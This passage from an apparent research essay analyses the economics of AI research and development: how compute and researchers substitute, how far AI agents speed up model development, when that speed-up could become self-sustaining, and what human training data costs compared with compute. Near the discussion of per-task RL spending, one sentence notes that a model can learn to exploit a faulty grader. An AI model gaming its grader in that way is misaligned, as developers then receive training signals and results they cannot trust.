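The value of σ matters most when one input grows much faster than the other. Suppose γ is one half and a laboratory multiplies its research labour, perhaps by adding AI researchers, while its compute for experiments stays the same.

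| Elasticity σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Research effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times as much | 35 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

With an elasticity of 0.5, effort can never more than double, however much labour the laboratory adds.

Nobody can observe F directly, so Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from the way laboratories divide their budgets. A laboratory that wants a given research effort at the lowest cost will choose its inputs so that

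ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + σ ln(γ/(1 − γ)),

where w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. The last term is a constant. If compute per researcher rises steeply whenever compute gets cheaper relative to wages, σ is large. Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The slope gave σ = 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

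Whitfill and Wu then considered that an experiment on a small model might not show what will happen in a large one, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the largest current model. If that model takes 100 units of compute to train, three full-size experiments take 300 units. When the next model takes 1,000 units, the same three experiments take 3,000. They therefore replaced K in the production function with the number of such experiments a laboratory could run with its compute. This version gave σ = −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity near zero would make experiments and researchers almost perfect complements.

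The two results imply very different responses to cheaper compute. Suppose a laboratory splits its budget equally between compute and researchers, and compute then becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. With an elasticity of 2.58, the laboratory would use 10^2.58, or about 380, times as much compute per researcher. Its spending on compute per dollar of wages would rise 38-fold, and researchers' share of the budget would fall from 50% to under 3%. With an elasticity of zero, compute per researcher would stay the same, spending on compute per dollar of wages would fall to a tenth, and researchers' share would rise to 91%.

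Both estimates cover the same period, when laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute. The price of a calculation fell, so the growing share looks like a switch to the cheaper input. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a near-full-size experiment rose relative to wages. By that measure, laboratories seem to have kept paying for experiments because they could not do without them.

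### How much the estimates can bear

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. If the true ratio was different but steady, the estimates would hardly change, because the error would go into the constant. If it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a ratio of one to three.

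The assumption is a particular problem for the second version because it fixes the number of near-full-size experiments at the same value in all 27 observations. For a given amount of training compute, only the number of employees can then vary. The regression therefore tests whether laboratories with equal training compute employed fewer people when wages were high relative to the price of compute. Apparently they did not, but this is little evidence of what a laboratory could achieve with more experiments and fewer people.

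The other figures are rough too. Headcounts include sales and office staff, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company was using. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 1.49. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89, just below 1, which would make compute and researchers complements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

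Cunningham's team suggests a direct test in which a laboratory gives research groups randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measures what they achieve. That would be expensive, and it would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

### Evidence from published research

Individual research papers provide more observations than company accounts do. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, used papers on classifying ImageNet pictures and finding objects in COCO. For each model, they recorded the compute it used and how far it improved on the systems researchers then used for comparison. To measure each team's skill, they trained a neural network on the publication records of the teams behind 49,251 machine-learning papers. The network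 compressed each team's record into one number that predicted citations and the standing of the journal.

In image classification, 1% more compute was associated with 0.11–0.14% faster progress, and 1% more skill with 0.25–0.35% faster progress. Compute mattered more in object detection, where the figures were about 0.25% for compute and 0.32–0.35% for skill. A research team that divided its budget in proportion to these effects would spend 29–44% of it on compute, whereas equipment usually takes less than 20% of spending in American science and engineering. This research therefore depended heavily on compute even before 2022, though more than half of the budget would still go to people.

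Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated the elasticity of substitution and got values close to 1, between Whitfill and Wu's two results. At exactly 1, the split of the budget between compute and researchers doesn't change when compute gets cheaper. Their evidence covers only two vision tasks up to 2021, and predicted citations are an imperfect measure of skill. The compute figures probably leave out unreported failed attempts, which would make research look less dependent on compute than it was.

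Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, note that over a longer period, computing resources have doubled about every two years, while AI papers and patents have doubled about every ten. In American research organisations, about 20% of the value produced goes to capital such as computers and buildings, and the rest goes to employees. Assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1, output should then rise with the 0.2 power of compute. Compute grows 32-fold in ten years, and 32^0.2 is 2, so output would double with the same number of researchers. Performance on machine-learning tests improved faster, doubling in about three years or less. One likely reason is that AI's share of all computing has grown, whereas Douglas and Verstyuk assume it stayed constant.

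### Running AI agents as researchers

These estimates mostly cover years when AI did little research itself. Google's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, improved code that a program could score. Laboratories have since given agents a much wider range of work.

Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning that it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

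Anthropic based these figures on internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's warnings that there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to assess AI-generated work is risky. The percentage can also mislead because agents make small jobs easier to take on. If people complete 100 tasks as before and agents lead another 35 that nobody would otherwise have done, AI leads 26% of the tasks without having replaced anyone.

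Anthropic's spending on agents is easier to interpret. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports figures from the company's filing for its sale of shares in November 2026. In April, the value of Anthropic's own use of its language model, Claude, passed its monthly personnel costs for the first time. By September, this use had grown to more than 250 times its January level. Anthropic valued this use at customer prices, which presumably exceed its own costs, and left stock out of the personnel costs. If cash salaries are 40% of total pay, as Whitfill and Wu assume for such companies, the full cost of staff was about 2.5 times the reported figure. But usage was doubling roughly every month, so its value would have passed the full cost of staff by about June.

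OpenAI has published less, but the change there has also been rapid. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 statement that the share of research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must therefore have started below 1%.

### What agents do well and badly

Agents have become very good at reproducing existing research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results when given its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test 15 months later. They also do well at optimisation, where the goal is to improve a number such as running time. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on such problems, but often fail at complex debugging.

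Choosing the next research step is harder to test. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite these results, which come from the company's own comparison.

Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies from outside the company, with mixed results. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2025), by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with people's ideas. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), by Trehan and Chopra, draws on four attempts at autonomous research and describes weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out. Four attempts are too few to establish how often agents fail.

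### Supervising the agents

The new human work consists largely of instructing agents and checking what they produce. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* summarises Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own staff. Agents' total working hours passed those of employees in March. By August, agents directed by employees worked six times as many hours as the employees did. Yet agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer a question, make a decision or approve something. Setting up, directing and supervising AI accounted for 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% the following spring.

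However, an agent's hour isn't equal to a person's. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian news report on the same study, explains that the hours include computation and tool use, whether or not the result was useful. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week.

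Beginners' share of Anthropic's new technical employees also fell from 27% to 9% between January 2025 and June 2026. The technical teams kept growing, so this doesn't mean that compute reduced the total number of researchers and engineers. Agents may not have caused the change, because the company was also growing and reorganising quickly. But it fits the pattern of earlier cases, in which the remaining work needed more expertise.

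Code review has become a particular constraint. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company describes this as an example of Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose writing code takes 60% of a project and reviewing and deciding take the rest. Making the writing ten times faster makes the project only 2.2 times faster, and even instant code would make it only 2.5 times faster. People would then account for 87% of the project's duration in the first case and all of it in the second, although they work no longer than before.

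### How much faster research has become

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research are smaller when they measure something closer to the final result. Rai reports that Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In informal polls in October, some employees thought that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Neither figure measures how quickly the models improve.

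METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys. In its review of the company's February risk report, it concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and earlier METR research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also objected that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating it fully.

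METR then worked with Anthropic from August to October 2026 to measure progress more directly. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR had access to training information, computing capacity, unreleased test results and staff. Using the company's own index of test results, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, it gave a range of 1.3 to 3. Growth in compute did not explain the acceleration, and METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research and development.

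This is stronger evidence than a staff poll, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. The index also favours tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people, but METR saw signs that agents working independently could soon matter more.

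### Whether the speed-up can feed itself

A laboratory can progress twice as fast because of AI and then stay at that pace. For progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, each improvement in the models would have to make the next one come faster.

Whitfill and Wu work out when this could happen if AI can fully replace human researchers. In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, grows at the rate

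dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

Here θ is a constant, φ measures how past progress affects further progress, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work when many researchers work at once. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows along with A. Whitfill and Wu ask when A would grow explosively with a fixed number of chips:

- If compute and labour are substitutes (σ above 1), the condition is φ + λ > 1.
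- If σ is exactly 1, it is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1.
- If they are complements (σ below 1), it is φ > 1, because the fixed supply of experiments limits research effort.

With φ at 0.4 and λ at 0.8, for example, the sum is 1.2 and growth explodes if compute and labour are substitutes. If σ is 1 and γ is 0.4, the sum is 0.88 and growth does not explode. Whitfill and Wu consider φ above 1 implausible, since a constant number of human researchers would then be enough for explosive growth. Whether growth explodes therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which they could not determine from their data.

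Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid this difficulty by estimating the strength of the whole loop. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests on one scale. The loop has three parts:

1. A more capable model increases research effort by some percentage per point. This is the number they most need and know least about.
2. More research effort improves algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed for a given capability, has roughly tripled each year, and so have the inputs to research. In the long run, therefore, 1% more effort goes with about 1% more efficiency.
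3. More efficient algorithms produce a more capable model. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

If one extra point raised research effort by 15%, efficiency would eventually rise by about 15%, which would add 15 × 0.065, or about one more point. If each extra point raises research effort by more than 15%, each round is bigger than the last and the acceleration sustains itself, but if it raises effort by less, the effect dies out.

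To see where research stands, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI had no effect on engineers' productivity at the start and quadrupled it by the end, a figure from an Anthropic staff survey that they consider very likely too high. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, well below the 15% threshold, which would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

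The average could hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the latest gain would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to increase as models improve, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Their threshold is also uncertain. They use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold growth. If the tenfold estimate is right and research inputs only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% estimate exceeds it. But research inputs may have more than tripled each year since laboratories began running so many agents, which would raise the threshold. The calculation also leaves out limits on data and other sources of growth, such as revenue from better models that pays for more chips.

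Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be brief if agents improve only some parts of training. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. If two necessary stages of training each use half of the compute and agents make one need almost no compute, the total falls by almost half, and further savings must come from the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most with improvements that take little compute to test, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures, which take a lot of compute to test.

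## What human data costs compared with compute

Estimates of what human data costs range from about a twentieth of the cost of compute to thousands of times as much. They differ mainly because they include different things. The figure for human data may be what data suppliers charge, what their contractors earn, or what people would have charged for text they wrote for other reasons. The figure for compute may cover only the final training run, which produces the released model, or also the experiments that led to it.

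### Suppliers' revenue and final training runs

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang found that the estimated 2024 revenue of the major labelling companies was 3.1 times the cost of the compute used to train leading models of that year. The companies included Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, and the models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3.

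These totals cover different amounts of work. The suppliers' revenue comes from all their customers, and some of the data goes into experiments and unreleased models. The compute total covers only the final runs, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge in a footnote.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much this leaves out. They took total research and development (R&D) compute spending from press reports for OpenAI and from stock-market filings for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. For most of the released models, they then worked out the cost of the final run from the number of operations:

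cost = FLOP / (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second takes about 3.4 million chip-hours and costs $6.7 million. Final training runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough guess about one video model and would be about 12% without it.

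If the companies in Zhu and Kang's comparison spent similar shares of their R&D compute budgets on final runs, their total R&D compute cost 4 to 10 times as much as those runs. Labelling revenue would then be 0.3 to 0.7 times the cost of that compute. A simpler comparison also suggests that labelling costs less than compute. Scale AI's revenue from all its customers was about $870 million in 2024, while OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on R&D compute.

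Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, largely because of Mercor. The figure may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates. It can't be the growth in their combined revenue, because Mercor's rise from $1 million to $100 million a year added only $99 million to a total that included Scale's $870 million.

Zhu and Kang then compare data and compute costs for two individual models, assuming that a person would charge $100 to produce each data item. MiniMax-M1 used about 140,000 items in reinforcement learning. At that price they would cost $14 million, or 28 times the roughly $500,000 spent on compute for its training. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used 600 items, which would cost $60,000, or 167 times the $360 spent on compute. These ratios depend on the assumed price, but the data would cost more than the compute at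 any price above $3.57 an item for MiniMax-M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL.

But developers often get such items from existing collections or other models. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in the year to September 2025, according to Denain and Wu. Even if it had paid people $14 million for the data, that would have been about a tenth of what it spent on R&D compute.

### How OpenAI divided its compute

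The OpenAI figures come from documents shown to investors in September 2024. They listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for running models for customers, and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was an accounting one that spread the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, and so estimated 2024 research spending at about $2 billion and total R&D compute at about $5 billion. The documents included projections for the last quarter, so the totals are approximate.

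About $500 million of the $5 billion went to final runs, and GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of that. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With 70,000 chips, 120 days and $2 an hour, the cost is about $400 million. It ranges from $130 million with the lowest values to $1.2 billion with the highest, so the 10% share for final runs could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

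This split also helps explain why Whitfill and Wu's 1:3 ratio of research to training compute conflicts with the estimate that experiments took 90%. Their ratio matches the $1 billion for research and $3 billion for training in the documents, while the 90% estimate counts everything except final runs as experiments. Much of what OpenAI called training therefore seems to have been trial runs, unreleased models and similar work.

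Laboratories use some of this compute to generate synthetic training examples that replace human data. When a company switches from buying examples to generating them, its spending on human data falls and its spending on R&D compute rises, and both changes lower the ratio of human data to R&D compute.

### Environment budgets

Human data looks much cheaper in Barber and Denain's January 2026 account of RL environments. They cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. They compare this with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on R&D compute in 2026, which gives a ratio of about 0.05.

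The two figures belong to different companies, and Anthropic is the smaller one. It spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If it spent 40% of $19 billion, or $7.6 billion, on R&D compute in 2026, the environment budget would be about 13% of that. The budget was only under discussion. It leaves out ratings, demonstrations and other human data, but includes software and suppliers' profits as well as experts' time.

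The compute figure may also be out of date. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, though this includes compute for serving customers.

### What suppliers earn in 2026

Suppliers' revenue is a broader measure of spending on human data. Most of the latest figures are run rates (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12), so they exceed what a fast-growing company has earned over the past year.

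- Mercor reached a run rate of $2 billion in June 2026, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Its actual revenue in the first half of the year was $614 million, and about 91% of that came from companies that build foundation models.
- Surge AI took in $1.4 billion in 2025, according to Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*. This is a weaker source than the others.
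- Handshake's AI-training business had a run rate of nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million, as Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, report.
- Micro1 went from $100 million to $500 million in eight months, according to an August article by Inc. Russia. After paying its contractors, it kept $150–200 million of the $500 million.
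- Snorkel AI passed $350 million in September, up from about $20 million a year earlier, according to Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*.

Together these come to about $5.3 billion a year. Scale AI has published no comparable figure for 2026, but adding the $2 billion it expected in 2025 raises the total to about $7.3 billion. That is 15% of what OpenAI, just one of the suppliers' customers, expected to spend on compute in 2026, and 38% of its projected spending on R&D compute. The total leaves out smaller suppliers and the laboratories' own data teams. Micro1's chief executive put the whole market at $10–15 billion in TechCrunch's *Micro1, a Scale AI competitor, touts crossing $100M ARR*, but he has an interest in a high estimate.

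Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that contractors get 60–70% of what Mercor bills, or more than $4 million a day, compared with $1.5 million in October 2025. If the suppliers in Zhu and Kang's comparison also paid out two-thirds of their revenue, counting only wages would lower the ratio from 3.1 to about 2.1, still measured against final training runs.

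Data suppliers spend part of their revenue on compute. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, which don't include contractors' pay. At Snorkel, experts design the tasks and rubrics, and AI does much of the checking. A supplier can also sell the same data to several laboratories. Micro1 keeps 80–90% of the revenue from such ready-made data, so the amount a customer pays can be a poor guide to how much human work went into the data.

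### The compute behind a single task

Company totals don't show how much a laboratory should spend on each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) address this in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* by calculating how much compute a task uses over its lifetime. They work at Mechanize, which sells RL tasks and would gain if laboratories paid more for them.

They expected an attempt at a task to take about 500,000 tokens by the summer of 2026. At $15 per million tokens, which is what xAI then charged customers for Grok 4 output, each attempt would cost $7.50. Making 64 attempts at the task in one training run would use $480 of compute, and using the task in five such runs would bring the total to $2,400.

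The cost of compute depends heavily on the number of tokens. Attempts at the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test from 2024, averaged about 20,000 tokens. Erdil and colleagues put the average for the most advanced training tasks in August 2025 at about 100,000, and reached 500,000 by assuming that attempts would keep getting five times longer each year. The last column compares the cost of compute with the usual price of a task, which Barber and Denain's interviewees said was $200 to $2,000.

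| Tokens per attempt | Compute per attempt | 64 attempts | Five uses | Task price divided by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $0.30 | $19.20 | $96 | 2.1 to 21 |
| 100,000 | $1.50 | $96 | $480 | 0.4 to 4.2 |
| 500,000 | $7.50 | $480 | $2,400 | 0.08 to 0.8 |

Erdil and colleagues attribute the 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, but R1-Zero made only 16 attempts at each problem. With 16 attempts, the bottom row's total would be $600. Still, 64 is plausible for hard tasks that a model rarely solves.

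Expensive tasks can be worth buying because a bad task uses as much compute as a good one. Suppose that 40% of $100 tasks teach the model something useful, compared with 90% of $1,000 tasks. If each task uses $2,400 of compute, the total cost per useful task is $2,500/0.4 = $6,250 for the $100 tasks and $3,400/0.9 = $3,778 for the $1,000 tasks. If each uses only $96 of compute, the totals are $490 and $1,218, so the $100 tasks are better. At these invented success rates, the $1,000 tasks are cheaper per useful task once each task uses more than $620 of compute.

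In this sense careful human work and compute are complements, because extra attempts don't repair a faulty grader and a well-designed task is of little use without enough compute to train a model on it. Erdil and colleagues therefore expected laboratories to spend a few thousand dollars per task within about a year, and to raise spending on tasks and compute in proportion. Proportional spending would not prove that the two are complements, however, because a company with a growing budget may also buy more of two substitutes. A laboratory can limit the compute it wastes on a faulty task by trying the task a few times and dropping it if every attempt fails, although this won't reveal a grader that the model later learns to exploit.

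Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees with the direction of this argument but thinks that it overstates spending on the average environment by perhaps ten times or more. He has three objections:

- Laboratories also train on many smaller tasks that need far fewer tokens. He suggests $0.10 to $1 for a long attempt, which would make 320 attempts cost $32 to $320.
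- The price customers pay can easily be three times what the compute costs the laboratory. Correcting for this alone would reduce $2,400 to $800.
- Laboratories can buy more chips through an established industry, whereas good environments are hard to scale up quickly. He therefore expects spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on RL compute.

Erdil and colleagues chose the customer price because a laboratory can't sell time on chips it is using for training. This is reasonable if customers would buy all the spare capacity at that price, but less so if the laboratory would have to lower its price to sell more. Compute was scarce in 2026, when GPU-hour prices rose by about 30%, according to Epoch AI, so the true cost may lie between the two figures. Greenblatt also accepts that the hardest software tasks could justify much higher spending.

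Barber and Denain's prices, from about five months after the forecast, are mostly below the few thousand dollars that Erdil and colleagues expected. Interviewees had rarely seen prices of $20,000, and those were mainly for complex software tasks. Exclusive rights to a task cost four to five times as much. The environment may cost extra. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, or $100 per task if it supports 200 tasks. A faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost about $300,000, or $1,500 per task if it also supports 200.

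### The price of text that people wrote for free

Developers buy labels and tasks, but they have taken most of their pretraining text from the web without paying for it. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated the cost of paying people to write the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. To keep the estimate low, they assumed that people write 30 words a minute without stopping to think. They assumed a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries.

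At that rate, 1,800 words cost $3.85 and a trillion words about $2.1 billion. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, counted as one word each, would cost about $32 billion, about 6,000 times the $5.3 million cost of pretraining the model at $2 per chip-hour. Kandpal and Raffel give the same ratio for DeepSeek-V3 and about 300 for GPT-4. Their summary gives a range of 10 to 1,000 for all the models, which excludes their own figure for DeepSeek-V3. That figure is so high partly because the model's training was cheap, and more efficient training raises the ratio even when the amount of text stays the same.

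The wage assumptions probably make the estimate too low. At those wages, the text of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* is valued at about $86,000, but its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce, not counting printing. But Kandpal and Raffel count the full cost of the text for each model, even though many developers train on the same web pages. If 20 developers split the $32 billion estimated for DeepSeek-V3's text, each would pay $1.6 billion, still about 300 times the cost of pretraining that model.

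This cost differs from a supplier's invoice because most of the writers received nothing from AI developers, though some publishers and websites have sold licences. Kandpal and Raffel argue that developers should pay the unpaid writers too. They also present the opposing view that a model learns from text much as a person does, and that a programmer who learns something from a blog post doesn't owe its author a share of the resulting pay rise. Whichever side is right, the estimate shows that pretraining depends on a huge amount of past human work, which the cost of a training run leaves out.

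### Researchers' pay

Researchers' salaries are also a human cost, but Zhu and Kang leave them out, and Kandpal and Raffel sometimes include them in the cost of training. Kandpal and Raffel follow a method from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), who added up hardware and energy costs and, for a few models, also estimated staff pay from public salary data and the number of contributors named in the model's technical report.

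Those contributors also worked on the experiments, so their share of the total depends on how much compute the estimate includes. Suppose 500 people who each cost $500,000 a year spend six months on a model, which comes to $125 million. If the estimate includes only a final run costing $100 million, staff make up 56% of the combined cost. If it includes all R&D compute, and the final run is a tenth of that, as it was at OpenAI, compute costs $1 billion and the staff share falls to 11%. Including the cost of running AI agents reduces the share further. By Anthropic's own valuation, that cost now exceeds its personnel costs.

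### The estimates side by side

A ratio above 1 means that the human side costs more. The second and fifth rows combine figures from two sources.

| Who counted | Human side | Compute side | Year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang | Revenue of major labelling companies | Final runs of leading models | 2024 | 3.1 |
| Zhu and Kang, adjusted with shares from Denain and Wu | The same | All R&D compute | 2024 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
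| Zhu and Kang | MiniMax-M1's RL data at an assumed $100 an item | Compute for training MiniMax-M1 | 2025 | 28 |
| Barber and Denain | Environment budget discussed at Anthropic | OpenAI's projected R&D compute | 2026 | 0.05 |
| Erdil and colleagues, with prices from Barber and Denain | Price of one task | Five uses at 500,000 tokens an attempt | 2025–2026 | 0.08 to 0.8 |
| Kandpal and Raffel | Writing the pretraining text again at $3.85 an hour | Training cost, sometimes including staff | 2016–2024 | 10 to 1,000 (DeepSeek-V3: 6,000) |

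## Whether human expertise limits the pace of progress

AI companies seem to spend much less on human data than on compute, but a cheap input can still limit the pace of progress. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that models have improved mainly through more and better data, much of it made by experts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agrees with Patel that most of the money goes to compute, but thinks that companies could have progressed almost as fast with far fewer experts.

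### Patel's case for data

Patel claims that today's models learn very inefficiently, so developers have to supply a great deal of data for every skill. Even reinforcement learning needs some early successes, so experts must provide examples first. Patel estimates that each skill requires hundreds of experts or more.

Patel compares a model with a child to show how inefficiently models learn. A person who hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. The largest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is 50,000 to a million times as much. Counting everything a child sees and hears would raise the child's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens and shrink the gap a lot. Patel replies that blind and deaf people receive much less of this and are just as intelligent. He also doubts that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining,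 since the human genome is about 3 gigabytes and a large model's weights take up terabytes.

But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because a model learns far more languages and subjects than any one person. It's also weak evidence about paid experts, since most of those trillions of tokens come from text that people wrote for other reasons. Patel supports his point better when he argues that a pretrained model still needs masses of examples to learn one more skill, while an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language.

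### How much data a bigger model could save

Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps a big enough model would need no more data than a person. Patel tests this with the Chinchilla formula, which DeepMind researchers fitted to the results of many training runs. It gives a language model's average prediction error as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that remains however large both become. A and B are constants, α is 0.34 and β is 0.28.

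Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. If a developer has divided a fixed amount of compute as well as possible, moving 1% from tokens to weights neither helps nor hurts, which means that

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The weights term is then 0.28/0.34 = 0.82 times the data term, and the two together are 1.82 times the data term. With unlimited weights, the weights term disappears. The data term can then grow to 1.82 times its old size before the model gets any worse, so the developer can reduce the data by a factor of

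(0.62/0.34)^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

Patel rounds this to 10. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, 20 times the 5 trillion weights he assumes for a leading model. By the same formula, having 20 times as many weights would reduce the data needed by a factor of only 4.5.

The factor of 8.5 assumes that the developer divided compute optimally between model size and data, but most developers train smaller models on more data because small models are cheaper to run. For a model with 100 times the optimal number of tokens per weight, the formula gives a saving of about 200-fold, though part of that saving comes from undoing the choice of a small model. This is still far below 50,000, so Patel's conclusion holds for such models too. However, the formula describes the training methods it was fitted to, and a better learning method could require different constants or a different formula.

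### What the speed of imitators shows

Patel's other evidence is that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Epoch AI. A competitor can collect a closed model's answers and train on them, but can't see its architecture or training settings. Patel infers that data must be the main source of progress, because catching up would otherwise be harder.

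This inference is weak because a model's answers reflect everything that went into it, including its architecture and training compute, so a competitor who copies them benefits from all of those too. Competitors can also catch up in other ways. Patel (2025) suggested in an earlier essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, that poached staff, rumours or reverse engineering might be what stops any laboratory from getting far ahead.

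### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt estimates that if each company's spending on expert-made data had stayed at about $100 million a year, AI progress would be less than 25% slower. He counts only the cost of having people make or label individual items, not research into better ways of making data, which he thinks matters more.

Greenblatt's first reason is that companies spend far more on researchers and on compute for experiments than on data. In an interview with him, Patel cited a report that Google was paying nearly $2 billion for Mechanize, which sells RL tasks, as a sign of how much laboratories value expert data. Greenblatt replied that by this measure compute and staff must matter much more, and guessed that compute costs 10 to 20 times as much as data. Patel compared data to oil, which makes up about 1.5% of GDP although the economy would stop without it.

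A spending share is a good guide to the effect of a small cut, but Greenblatt's cap implies a large cut. Suppose a company that spends $1 billion a year on expert data cuts that spending to $100 million and changes nothing else. If it had been splitting its money optimally between data and compute, the CES formula used earlier for researchers and compute gives the loss of research effort.

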